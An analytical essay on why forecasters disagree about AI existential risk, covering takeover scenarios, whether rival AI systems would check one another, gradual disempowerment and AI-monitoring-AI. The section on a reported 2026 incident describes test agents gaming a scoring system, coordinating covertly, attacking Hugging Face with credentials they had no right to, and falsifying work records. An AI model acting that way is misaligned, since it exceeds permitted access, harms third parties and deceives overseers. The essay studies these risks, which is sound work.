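If low estimators doubted only that AI could reach everyone, they should agree with high estimators about disasters that leave many survivors. We can test this with the 2023 medians for AI killing over 60% of humanity within five years. Dividing each group's median for existential catastrophe by its median for this smaller disaster gives roughly the chance the group assigned to the smaller disaster becoming an existential catastrophe.

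| | Skeptics | Concerned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 60% of humanity | 1% | 32% | 32 |
| Existential catastrophe, if it does | 12% | 63% | 5.2 |
| Existential catastrophe | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |

(The middle row is only approximate, because medians of different questions may come from different people, and a collapse could take longer than five years.)

The skeptics thought the last step was much harder, but that step accounts for only 32% of the gap between the groups on the logarithmic measure used for Carlsmith's premises. The other 68% comes from their different estimates of the chance of a disaster that would leave up to three billion people alive. If the skeptics had accepted the concerned group's 63% for the last step, their estimate of existential catastrophe would have risen from 0.12% to only about 0.6%.

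The medians for AI intentionally causing extinction, 0.02% and 12%, are even further apart. Disagreement about the chance of an AI disaster that kills 60% of humanity accounts for about half of that gap. The difficulty of reaching remote people can't explain all of the other half, because the extinction question also requires the AI to cause extinction intentionally, whereas a disaster that kills 60% could be an accident or the work of humans using AI.

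The 2022 tournament gives similar evidence with larger groups. It defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity. AI experts gave a median of 12% for a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 and 3% for extinction, while superforecasters gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The experts' estimates were 5.6 and 7.9 times as high, respectively. On the same logarithmic measure, only 16% of the gap between the groups' extinction estimates comes from the step from catastrophe to extinction. Both groups thought this step was hard, since the experts put extinction at a quarter of their estimate for catastrophe, and the superforecasters at a little under a fifth.

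The participants discussed the same question in 2023, after Pascal noticed that skeptics seemed to think the death of 60% of people was about ten times as likely as the death of 99.9%. Several skeptics said the gap was mainly about what an AI could do. One (alias Dean) thought the smaller disaster was only 1.4 times as likely as the larger one, and another (alias Hank) thought it was four or five times as likely. Blake told Wesley that he put the chance of catastrophes far short of extinction at 1.5% and the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.1%. Wesley concluded that most of their disagreement wasn't about how hard humans are to kill, but Blake thought it was a mix.

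It is less clear whether the skeptics' 1% reflects doubts about acting in the physical world. Killing billions of people is also a physical task, but Ike thought an all-out nuclear war with existing weapons would be highly likely to kill 60% of humanity, and Hank also said that people already have the technology. If the means exist, these skeptics must have doubted either that an AI would want to use them or that it would be powerful enough to get control of them and keep people from stopping it.

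### Takeover without mass death

An AI that wanted to control people rather than kill everyone would avoid the second obstacle completely, because it would not need to find people in remote places such as the Sahara. It would also avoid much of the first, because the people it ruled could keep running the mines, power stations and repair shops. The fourth item on RAND's list, carrying on without human support, would no longer be necessary. Flint thought an AI was much more likely to subjugate people than to exterminate them, partly because people are a resource.

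A hostile AI would still have to make enough people obey it and prevent the rest from switching it off. A dictator has a similar problem, because he is no stronger than anyone else and depends on soldiers and officials who obey partly because they expect others to obey. An AI that controlled money, communications and weapons might hold power in the same way. But dictators usually start with human allies who expect to share the benefits, and an AI that has only just turned against its makers may have none. Armies and ordinary people's refusal to cooperate are therefore better reasons to doubt a takeover than slow robotics or remote islands.

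These obstacles would be much smaller if people had already put AI in charge of important systems. Some of the 2022 forecasters thought people would see this as too risky, and others thought it would be too efficient to resist. In the 2023 study, one skeptic raised their estimate from 0.1% to 0.12%, partly because people might come to depend on AI tools so much that they would be less likely to keep them out of places where they could do harm.

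Another skeptic went much further: "When we get to vastly superintelligent AI, of course it will take power." This skeptic's estimate of catastrophe was low because they expected the AI to have human-friendly values, not because they expected physical obstacles to stop it. They thought people would train it on human data and build it from earlier systems that already had such values.

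## Would many AI systems keep one another in check?

Besides armies, uncooperative humans and remote islands, a hostile AI might have to contend with other AI systems. If several of them were nearly as capable as it was and had different goals, it could lose despite being far smarter than any human.

### The case for a balance

Rosenberg and colleagues asked all participants in the 2023 study for the best arguments on the skeptics' side, and the fullest statement of this one came from a participant who was worried about AI (alias Stella). Stella answered that if progress is smooth, a superintelligent AI may face many others that are nearly as capable and have an interest in stopping it. Stella thought a large community of AI systems with different interests might "have reason to simply uphold current social and economic systems", so gradual progress might avoid existential risk by default.

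Some skeptics had similar ideas. Ike expected humans to fight a hostile AI using nearly equal AI systems of their own. Kim thought AI systems that wanted to preserve themselves would try to stop anyone from developing a deadly one. James imagined AI systems that search for misaligned AI, other systems that search for misaligned searchers, and so on. He compared this arrangement to an immune system, with humans as some of the cells.

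Better-known versions of the argument rely on different safeguards. LeCun expects people to build and run many more well-behaved systems than rogue ones. In his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, which began in 2008, the economist Robin Hanson argued that useful innovations spread between competing projects, so no single project is likely to get far ahead of the rest. He added in *Prefer Law To Values* (2009) that humans need to share laws with capable machines more than they need to share values with them. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that advanced AI could consist of many specialised services, and that people can prevent them from colluding by giving them different knowledge and tasks, limiting their communication and having them check each other's work.

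LeCun's version of the argument relies on defensive AI systems that are on our side. Hanson's doesn't require the systems to care about us, and Drexler's requires people to keep them apart. An objection to one version may therefore not apply to another.

### What the argument needs

For a balance among AI systems to protect humanity, four things have to be true:

- **Small gaps.** No system, or group of systems that want the same thing, is far ahead of the others.
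- **Different goals.** The systems want different enough things that they would not all gain from a takeover.
- **Separate failures.** When one system turns hostile, the others usually don't.
- **Protection for humans.** Some of the systems that remain are both willing and able to protect human interests.

The first condition depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If the relevant capability doubles every two years, the leader's AI is better by a factor of

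2^(6/24) ≈ 1.2.

If AI capability doubles every month, a six-month lead makes a system 2⁶ = 64 times as capable as its rivals. The same lead in time can be harmless or decisive depending on how fast AI improves, so anyone who expects an intelligence explosion has good reason to doubt that AI systems would keep one another in check. Even with slow progress, a system could have much more power than equally capable ones if its owners gave it more computers or put it in charge of an army.

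The gaps must also stay small. If the balance had a 1% chance of breaking down each year, it would have about a 50% chance of breaking down within 70 years. With a 0.1% chance each year, it would have about a 7% chance. A breakdown would not have to end in catastrophe, but someone who relied only on the balance for a 0.1% estimate of catastrophe would need it to be very stable.

### Ten systems

The third condition matters more than it may seem. Imagine ten equally capable AI systems, each with a 30% chance of being hostile to humans. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten are hostile is

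0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000059,

or about 0.0006%. If they all fail together or not at all, it is 30%, about 50,000 times higher. Each system is just as likely to be hostile in both cases.

Whether independence helps also depends on how many hostile systems it takes to cause a disaster.

| Number of hostile systems needed | Chance if independent | Chance if they fail together |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.0006% | 30% |
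| More than half | 4.7% | 30% |
| At least one | 97% | 30% |

If attacking is much easier than defending, one hostile system could be enough to cause a catastrophe, and ten independent systems would be far worse than ten copies of one. One concerned participant in the 2023 study thought that destroying the world is much easier than defending it. The participant argued that an AI worse than humans in many ways could still be extremely destructive if it could copy itself and was superhuman at finding unknown software flaws. The balance argument therefore requires reasonably effective defence as well as systems that fail independently. The argument is more plausible for a takeover than for mass killing, because an AI that wants lasting control has to keep defeating the other systems, while one that only wants to kill people might need to succeed just once.

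Real systems would fall somewhere between the two columns. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten share whatever decides whether an AI is hostile, and a 90% chance that they are independent. The chance that all ten are hostile is then

0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 0.0006% ≈ 3%,

which is about 5,000 times the figure for independent systems. Nearly all of it comes from the first term. If failures are mostly independent, the chance that every system turns hostile is therefore almost entirely the chance that they have a flaw in common.

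There are several reasons to expect different AI systems to share flaws. Companies train their models on much of the same text, with similar methods, and they copy each other's successful ideas. The spread of innovations that Hanson expects to keep projects close together would also make them more alike, so the first and third conditions are hard to meet together. Carlsmith gave another reason in his reply to Aschenbrenner: nobody may know how to align any of the systems.

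Counting products or companies can also overstate the number of independent systems. If ten companies sell assistants built on three models, and assistants built on the same model fail together, there are only three independent systems. If each has a 30% chance of being hostile, the chance that all three are hostile is 0.3³, or 2.7%. The hundreds of millions of copies in Karnofsky's calculation could count as one system.

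AI systems with the same flaws would not necessarily work together. Two systems might both learn goals their makers didn't intend, but different ones. Both would be hostile to humans, yet they might still get in each other's way. Copies of the same system could also develop different goals as they do different work. Such differences would preserve some rivalry, but humans would still need at least one of the rivals to have a reason to protect them.

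### Who would protect humans?

Stella also gave a reason to doubt that the protectors would be strong enough. Stella expected that someone will eventually give a highly intelligent system a goal with no limit on how far to pursue it. Building a safe system first helps only if it can prevent people from building the unsafe one or block what the unsafe one does. But if the first system is safe because its makers have limited what it can do, it may be too weak to do either.

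However, developers can limit an AI in different ways. An AI that can't start actions without a human's permission may still be excellent at finding software flaws, and people could use it to fix those flaws before an attack. But an AI that must wait for a human to approve each step of a fast-moving fight would be at a serious disadvantage. The objection is therefore more convincing when applied to fighting a hostile AI that has already escaped than to securing computers in advance.

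Kim's version of the argument has a different weakness. Self-preservation would give AI systems no reason to stop an AI that threatened only humans. They might even welcome a change that freed land and electricity for their own use. They could protect humans as a side effect of protecting a shared power grid, or because they needed human workers, but both reasons would weaken as machines took over the work.

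### Bargains that leave humans out

AI systems that can't defeat each other may prefer a deal to a stalemate, and that deal could exclude humans. The balance of power in Europe, for example, did little to protect Africans. At the Berlin Conference of 1884 to 1885, European powers that distrusted each other agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African state took part.

One reply is that such a deal would be hard to make. The AI systems would have to find each other, trust each other and keep the plan secret, and any of them could gain by telling people about it. If ten systems took part and each independently had a 20% chance of giving the plan away, the chance that all ten kept quiet would be

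0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%.

This is the thinking behind Drexler's proposal to keep systems different and limit their communication. But it again assumes that the systems decide independently. Ten copies of a model that never informs on its partners would all keep quiet. Humans also need something to offer informers, so the argument is strongest while people still control the money and the computers.

A second reply comes from Hanson's point about law. If AI systems rely on property rights and contracts to keep the peace among themselves, taking everything from humans would set a precedent that could endanger any of them. This argument has some merit, since a system that expected stronger ones to appear later would want protection too. But many human societies have had secure property rights for some people while taking land from others. AI systems could likewise adopt a rule that excluded only humans,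 so none of them would have to fear losing its own protection.

Experiments with simulated markets give a little evidence that language models can reach such arrangements. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had models set prices for competing sellers. The models quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. This resembles a deal among rivals at a third party's expense, because the sellers' interests were partly opposed and customers paid the higher prices. However, the sellers in the main experiments all used the same model, and keeping prices high is much simpler than dividing up the world.

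### Conflict among AI systems

If the AI systems didn't reach a deal, they might fight, and humans could suffer badly even if every AI that wanted to rule them lost. An AI attacking a rival would have good reason to target data centres, power stations and communications, most of which people also need. It could also turn human armies against each other. One outcome the 2023 skeptics took seriously was a major collapse of civilisation, from wars or other disasters involving AI, followed by a recovery. Someone with that view could think a war among AI systems fairly likely and still think extinction very unlikely.

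The usual reply is that AI systems would deter one another from war. A war would destroy computers that all sides need, so capable systems should try hard to avoid one, as nuclear-armed states mostly have. AI systems might avoid war better than states do if they could inspect each other's code or make verifiable commitments.

But anything that makes AI systems good at avoiding war also makes them good at striking a bargain without us. The reply that they would find ways to trust each other also seems to conflict with the reply to the previous objection, which was that they would struggle to. The two replies could both be right if the systems cooperate well enough to keep the peace but not well enough to act together against humans, or if some of them bargain on our behalf. A defender of the balance needs a reason to expect one of these outcomes beyond the fact that the systems have different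 goals.

### Losing control without an attack

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could also lose control if AI improved slowly and no AI tried to take control, alone or with others. They start from the claim that economies, states and cultures mostly serve human interests for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also can't function without human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably well off.

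Consumer spending makes up around 70% of gross domestic product (GDP) in the United States, and for over a century around 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. People earn money by doing useful work, then spend it on what they want, which gives companies a reason to provide it. If AI does the work instead, less money goes to workers and companies have less reason to produce what people want. AI systems may also make more of the decisions about investment, hiring and suppliers.

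Competition drives the change. A company that insists on human oversight may be slower and more expensive than one that hands decisions to AI, so it loses business. Young people have less reason to learn skills that machines will soon have, so employers will need the machines even more. A government funded by taxes on AI profits depends less on its citizens and has less incentive to represent them.

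People also cannot easily use one part of society to protect another. If voters ask the government to preserve jobs, companies that profit from AI can spend some of their profits on changing its policy and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome from a worse one. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, perhaps because they own shares or receive a basic income, but they have little say in how the economy develops. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy and eventually food, because AI systems outbid them.

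This is a serious problem for Stella's argument, in which AI systems uphold current social and economic systems and humans are safe because those systems serve humans. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the institutions serve humans largely because they need humans. AI systems could keep every law and company in place, and block every attempt at a violent takeover, while the institutions gradually stopped serving humans. More rivalry would make this worse, since competition pushes companies and governments to replace people.

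One reply is that people would see this coming and stop it. They start with all the votes and nearly all the property, and a slow process gives them decades to tax AI companies, redistribute income or reserve some decisions for humans. Kulveit and colleagues answer that anyone who resists the pressure risks losing to someone who doesn't, so resisting takes coordination across companies and countries. That is difficult, but countries have sometimes agreed to limits that would have hurt any one of them acting alone. The argument is also based on incentives, and we can't tell from incentives alone whether the process would take twenty years or two hundred.

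Another reply is *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues and of a similar account by Kasirzadeh. It notes that accounts of this kind assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. If an accident, a chip shortage or a political backlash interrupted that progress, people would have a chance to reverse some of the loss. The assumption isn't unreasonable, but a forecaster should give it a probability, like any other step in the scenario.

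Someone with a low estimate of existential catastrophe, as the 2023 study defined it, could accept all of Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning without changing that estimate, because relative disempowerment would not count. Their scenario also involves no conflict that AI would have to win. Their argument is a reason to doubt that humans will stay in control, but it does not show that a hostile AI could defeat a community of other AI systems.

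### Agents that joined an attack

Most of this debate is about systems far more capable than today's. But in July 2026, AI agents cooperated on a large scale against the wishes of the people running them. The AI company OpenAI and two independent research organisations published accounts of the incident on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). One of the independent investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot".

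METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, gives the most detail about how the agents worked together in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, and meant to keep them isolated from each other. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some of these agents found a place where they could leave each other messages. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

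The agents divided up the work, and a few became coordinators who assigned tasks to others. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to try to learn how the test was scored. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly.

Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. METR describes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it. Another held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, but kept using credentials it had no right to use. In one case, agents restrained each other. One considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, worried that this would be manipulative,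 and asked the others for consent or a veto. Ethical objections then stopped the plan.

The agents were also surprisingly willing to make sacrifices. Some ran experiments to get results that would help the others, even though this would probably make them fail their own tasks. METR did not notice agents trying to free-ride on the others' work. Economists would expect free-riding to weaken a conspiracy, and the argument that someone will inform on the plotters relies on similar self-interest.

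### What the incident can't show about rivals

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal OpenAI model. The rest, a few dozen, ran on OpenAI's public model GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident is therefore good evidence that copies of one model can act together without anyone planning it, but weak evidence about systems from different developers. Although two models took part, they may have had similar training.

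The agents also had little reason to compete, because nearly all of them were trying to fool the same scoring system and a discovery by one could help hundreds. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, which might explain part of their behaviour, but METR did not investigate this. Rival AI systems, by contrast, would have conflicting goals, and their makers could train them to report each other. METR mentions that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, but this doesn't show whether one company's agents would cooperate with another's against people.

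A more informative experiment would put agents from several developers in the same environment, give them conflicting goals, and offer each a reward for exposing a plot. The balance argument would be seriously weakened if they conspired anyway, and supported if they reliably exposed each other, at least for systems of similar ability.

The incident bears more directly on one part of the argument, the use of AI to watch AI. The agents shared a mistaken belief that the scoring system would check the records of their work for cheating. They developed ways to falsify those records, and about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified entries. The falsifications METR found were all small, easily spotted tests, but more skilful ones would have been harder to detect.

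The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One summarised an attempt to deceive Hugging Face without making clear that it was malicious. METR found no specific case of lying, but could not rule it out. The investigators still thought that similar work would have been infeasible without these agents in the time they had.

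James's immune system would face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Its searchers would need to differ enough from the systems they watched to avoid sharing their flaws or point of view. Using another company's model as a searcher would help only to the extent that the two companies' models differ.

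## Are these doubts separate reasons or parts of a general scepticism?

People who give low estimates of AI catastrophe often hold several doubts at once. Someone may think that intelligence brings less power than people suppose, that robots will improve slowly, and that rival AI systems would keep a hostile one in check. These doubts could be separate reasons, each with its own evidence, or they could all come from one belief, such as that the world rarely changes as fast as people predict.

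Whether these doubts are separate reasons or part of a general scepticism affects what would change the mind of someone with a low estimate. A breakthrough in robotics should worry someone whose estimate depends on slow progress in robotics, but it may barely affect someone who doubts dramatic forecasts of every kind. The evidence so far fits a general outlook somewhat better than separate reasons, though differences over timing also play a part. But much of that evidence comes from 22 people whom researchers chose because they disagreed.

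### Four explanations

If the doubts are separate reasons, a person could give up one and keep the others. For example, learning that AI can easily hire people to do physical work would remove the doubt about robots but not the doubt about rival AI systems.

A general outlook would instead lower a person's probability estimate for every step of the argument. Someone who trusts people to respond well to danger will expect engineers to fix misaligned systems, governments to contain the ones that escape, and armies to defeat any that fight. This outlook is not necessarily a bias, since people may in fact respond well to danger.

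Timing offers another explanation. Someone who says that AI could not overpower humanity may only mean that it could not do so by 2100.

Finally, a person may start with a feeling that human extinction is absurdly unlikely, and then look for arguments to support it. People who give high estimates can do the same with a feeling of dread.

We would expect different evidence in each case:

| Explanation | If one obstacle disappeared | Estimates for other disasters | Over a longer period |
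|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reasons | Large rise for people who relied on it | No particular pattern | Gap remains |
| General outlook | Small rise | Also low | Gap remains |
| Timing | Rise only if AI could now win sooner | No particular pattern | Gap closes |
| Reasons found afterwards | No change, and new reasons appear | No particular pattern | No particular pattern |

More than one explanation could be true of the same person.

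### Small doubts at every step

A general outlook can produce a very low estimate without any large disagreement. Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to about 5.1%. Suppose Dana is a little more optimistic than Carlsmith about everything, and halves each of his numbers. Her total is then lower by a factor of

2⁶ = 64,

which makes it about 0.08%. Dana is a low estimator, but she never differs from Carlsmith by more than a factor of two. If she adopted his number for disempowerment, her total would rise only to 0.16%. On the logarithmic measure, each premise accounts for exactly one-sixth of the gap between them, so she has no single crux. If an interviewer asked for her main reason, any premise she named would leave five-sixths of the gap unexplained.

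Among Carlsmith's reviewers, Aschenbrenner resembles Dana more than Thorstad does, because two premises account for most of Thorstad's gap with Lifland. But evenly spread doubts alone don't show a general outlook, since six unrelated mild doubts would give the same numbers. Low estimates from the same people on questions outside AI would be better evidence.

### Is it only a matter of time?

If low estimators differ from high estimators mainly because they expect powerful AI to arrive later, the two groups' estimates should be much closer when everyone assumes that it arrives early. In a survey at the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, both with and without the assumption that AGI exists by 2070.

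| AI causes extinction | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, if AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

Assuming AGI by 2070 more than quadruples the superforecasters' estimate and triples the experts', so it closes only 18% of the gap between them on the logarithmic measure. Allowing another century closes a further 43%, leaving 39%.

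Doubt that AGI will arrive soon is therefore a fairly small part of this disagreement. A larger part is disagreement about how long extinction would take after AGI arrives, which depends partly on how capable people expect AI to be. Someone who thinks AGI could cause extinction by 2200 but not by 2100 may think the AI systems of the 2080s will still be too weak to do it.

The superforecasters' answers also fit a simpler view, that the risk is about the same every year. If AGI arrived in 2050, moving the deadline from 2100 to 2200 would extend the period of danger from 50 years to 150, and the chance of extinction would roughly triple, as their estimate did. The experts' estimate rose only from 6% to 7%, so they apparently expected most of the danger to come soon after AGI.

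The tournament had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but only some of the experts specialised in AI. The wording of the questions also matters. Both groups gave noticeably higher medians for AI causing extinction by 2100 in the main part of the tournament than in this survey. For 2200, the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave 6%, compared with 3% in this survey, but their question also counted a future in which people survive but lose most of their potential. Comparing answers within the survey is safer than comparing them between studies.

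### A thousand years of bad outcomes

The 2023 study seems to support the timing explanation more strongly, because the skeptics and the concerned group nearly agreed about bad outcomes over a thousand years. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with one of the researchers behind both studies. After hearing these figures, Rodriguez suggested that even the skeptics were not confident things would go well and mainly expected them to take longer to go badly.

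However, the comparison both extends the period and replaces existential catastrophe with a much broader set of outcomes.

| Outcome | Skeptics | Concerned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
| Any of the bad outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 |
| Any of the bad outcomes within a thousand years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

Broadening the outcome closes 70% of the gap on the logarithmic measure, while adding nine centuries closes only 24%. (The shares might differ if we extended the period first, but the study did not ask about existential catastrophe over a thousand years.)

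The broader set of outcomes includes people using AI in ways that make average human life miserable. The skeptics gave this a 4% chance by 2100 and the concerned group gave it 2%, making it one of the few outcomes the skeptics thought more likely. It may account for about half of the skeptics' 7.6%, and it does not require AI to overpower anyone. The agreement over a thousand years is therefore mostly that AI could do serious harm, and only partly that it will eventually be able to overpower us.

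Pascal, one of the concerned participants, guessed that his side saw this century as unusually dangerous and that skeptics expected roughly the same risk in each of the next few centuries. The medians support this. Dividing each period's probability by its length gives the skeptics about 0.10 percentage points of risk a year until 2100 and 0.12 a year in the following century, while the concerned group's risk falls from 0.45 points a year to 0.03.

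If the skeptics mainly thought that AI would take a long time to become strong enough to overpower humanity, we would expect their estimates of the risk per year to jump at some point. They don't jump before 2200, though they could later, since the last period covers more than 800 years. But we would also expect people who think the world usually changes slowly to give steady estimates.

### Slow change and untested theories

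Rosenberg and colleagues thought that many of the disagreements in the 2023 study went beyond AI. The skeptics tended to believe that complicated processes, such as developing and adopting a technology, take a long time. They also distrusted untested theories about the future. The concerned group tended to think that AI would change the world too much for the past to be a good guide.

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill everyone after humans had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would keep surviving alongside something smarter than themselves.

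One forecasting question tested attitudes to theory fairly directly. Participants imagined that by 2030 there was a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most people who had thought carefully about it expected to work. Concerned participants and skeptics both gave this a median probability of 5%. If it happened, the median concerned participant's estimate of existential catastrophe would fall from 25% to 2%, while the median skeptic's would not change. Experts chosen by the concerned side would judge whether the solution counted, so some skeptics may have distrusted the judges more than the theory.

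The skeptics took demonstrations more seriously. Their median estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if METR or a similar organisation found by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. So their outlook left them open to evidence, but made them demand a particular kind. That evidence may arrive late if AI first clearly demonstrates that it can overpower humanity by doing so.

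Blake defended the skeptics' distrust by listing earlier alarms, including the population bomb, panic about Halley's Comet and the Y2K computer bug. All of them had seemed well reasoned to many people at the time, Blake said, but the world turned out to be more complex than the theories. (Blake also listed nuclear war, and admitted that the jury was still out on that one.)

This is a reasonable argument for caution about any single theory of disaster, but the record is biased. Nobody would be alive to look back on a correct prediction of human extinction, so any list of past predictions will contain only failures. Smaller disasters are fairer tests because people would have survived to record them. Y2K is an awkward example because programmers spent years fixing the bug before it could cause much damage. That supports the skeptics' belief that people respond to danger, but not their belief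 that such warnings are usually wrong.

### Which things have to go wrong?

Three skeptics named the same main disagreement with the concerned group. They thought that catastrophe would require a long chain of specific events and that such chains are unlikely.

Teshi, a concerned participant, called this way of thinking "default-success". The forecaster lists everything that must go wrong for humans to die out, multiplies the probabilities and gets a low chance of extinction. Teshi thought many concerned participants did the opposite, which Teshi called "default-failure". They listed everything that must go right for humans to survive, multiplied those probabilities and got a low chance of survival.

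The two methods can give very different answers from the same numbers. Suppose there are four safeguards, and each independently has a 30% chance of failing. If catastrophe requires all four to fail, its probability is

0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8%.

If one failure is enough, it is

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%.

Neither calculation is wrong. The disagreement is about whether any one of the safeguards could save us or whether we need them all.

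A real conflict might combine both structures. An AI may have to get past every safeguard, which makes any one attempt unlikely to work. But there could be many attempts over the years, and humans would have to stop them all. If each attempt had the 0.8% chance above and there were 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 56%. People would learn from early attempts, so the attempts would not really be independent, but the safeguards would not be independent either.

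The number of steps can also affect the answer when it shouldn't. If we divide an event with a 50% chance into five steps, each step must have a chance of about 87%, given the steps before it. Someone who guesses about 80% for each step will get only 33% for the event. This error makes whichever outcome the forecaster divides into steps, catastrophe or survival, look too unlikely.

Multiplying many steps can't fully explain low estimates, though, because the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument gave a total probability well above the product of their medians for the individual steps.

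### How Blake reached one in a thousand

The recorded call between Blake and Wesley shows how hard it can be to find the belief behind a low estimate. Wesley compared humanity to a driver whose accelerator is stuck. The driver is still steering, but the car keeps speeding up and human reactions have a limit. Wesley could not say exactly how the driver would die, but was fairly sure it would happen unless someone fixed the engine. Someone who forecasts from the past might expect the driver to keep avoiding a crash, having avoided one so far. Wesley thought their real disagreement was about whether the situation was stable.

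Blake accepted the comparison up to a point, and would not have been surprised by a crash. But Blake said that forecasting extinction by 2100 is like predicting that the car will crash between mile marker 1 and mile marker 1.1. Blake found it suspicious that the dangerous period matched the lifetimes of the people discussing it, and compared this to the old belief that the Earth is at the centre of the universe.

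The moderator then asked whether Blake doubted that AI would become powerful enough within a century, or thought that even powerful AI would need much longer to kill everyone. Blake answered, "I don't know. Either/or. I don't rule either out." Later in the call, Blake said that the pace of technology mattered less than whether society would allow itself to be destroyed. Blake eventually agreed that it was perhaps fair to say that most of the probability was reserved for outcomes nobody had thought of.

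Wesley tried to separate the possibilities by asking Blake to imagine that a species far more intelligent than us arrived on Earth and wanted an atmosphere that would poison humans. If Blake would still expect humans to survive, they disagreed about how hard humans are to defeat, but if Blake would be terrified, they disagreed about whether AI would be like the aliens. The test is good because it leaves no doubt about arrival or motives. However, Blake agreed with the general point and asked what the question was, so the test didn't settle the matter at that point in the call.

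Someone could reach an estimate like Blake's without considering the individual steps. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. After n periods without the event, it gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) for the next period, which here is

1/3,002 ≈ 0.03%.

A forecaster might start from this number and triple it because AI looks dangerous, which would give 0.1%. Blake did not describe such a calculation, but the argument about mile markers has the same logic.

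This approach wrongly treats the 21st century like any other. Most of the skeptics themselves expected powerful AI by 2100, and no earlier century had anything comparable. If they are right, the dangerous period falls within our lifetimes because that is when powerful AI arrives, and noticing this is not self-centred. Wesley replied similarly that only something extraordinary could knock humanity off track, but that AI looked extraordinary.

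Blake's other answers also suggest an overall judgement rather than a few decisive doubts. Blake wrote of being roughly equally concerned about AI's means and its intentions, and thought humanity's own means and intentions mattered at least as much. Blake's estimate of existential catastrophe was 0.20%, and would rise to 0.22% if either METR found the dangerous abilities described above or a leading AI proved capable of sustained deception of human experts. Because neither discovery comes close to being a crux for Blake, it is hard to identify what would be one.

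### Estimates of other disasters

If a general outlook makes people doubt that AI will cause extinction, they should usually doubt that other things will too. Rosenberg and colleagues report that experts in the 2022 tournament gave higher chances than superforecasters to every potential cause of extinction, including nuclear weapons and biological risks, although the difference was much larger for AI. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger suggested that correlated beliefs about different risks might reflect a belief about how fragile or resilient the world is.

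| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of people die within five years, from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| At least 10% of people die within five years because of AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction because of AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

(The experts in the first two rows specialised in various risks, and those in the last two specialised in AI. "Any cause" includes AI, so these rows overstate the disagreement about everything else.)

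The superforecasters gave a 9% chance to a disaster that kills at least 800 million people, so they were not simply optimists. They thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause such a disaster. They disagreed with the experts much more about extinction than about mass death.

The pattern recurs in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts to assess whether faster science is worth its dangers. For a future "time of perils", the experts' forecasts imply a yearly risk of death 18 times as high as the superforecasters' do, and a yearly risk of extinction 143 times as high. Superforecasters seem particularly reluctant to expect that a disaster will kill everyone, whatever its cause.

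This is probably the best evidence for a general outlook, because it does not rely on people's own explanations of why they disagree. It also suggests that the outlook is about the most extreme outcomes, not danger in general. But the experts and superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about other causes even when asked about mass death, so beliefs specific to AI must matter too.

### Friends and colleagues

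People may also share an outlook because they know and trust each other. According to the tournament's records, 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement seeks the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members consider AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity. The 2023 study's researchers found the concerned participants partly through Open Philanthropy staff and other effective altruists.

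People in such a community read the same essays and hear the same estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached their views separately. The superforecasters also have their own community, whose members respect base rates and are suspicious of dramatic predictions. In 2023, the most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

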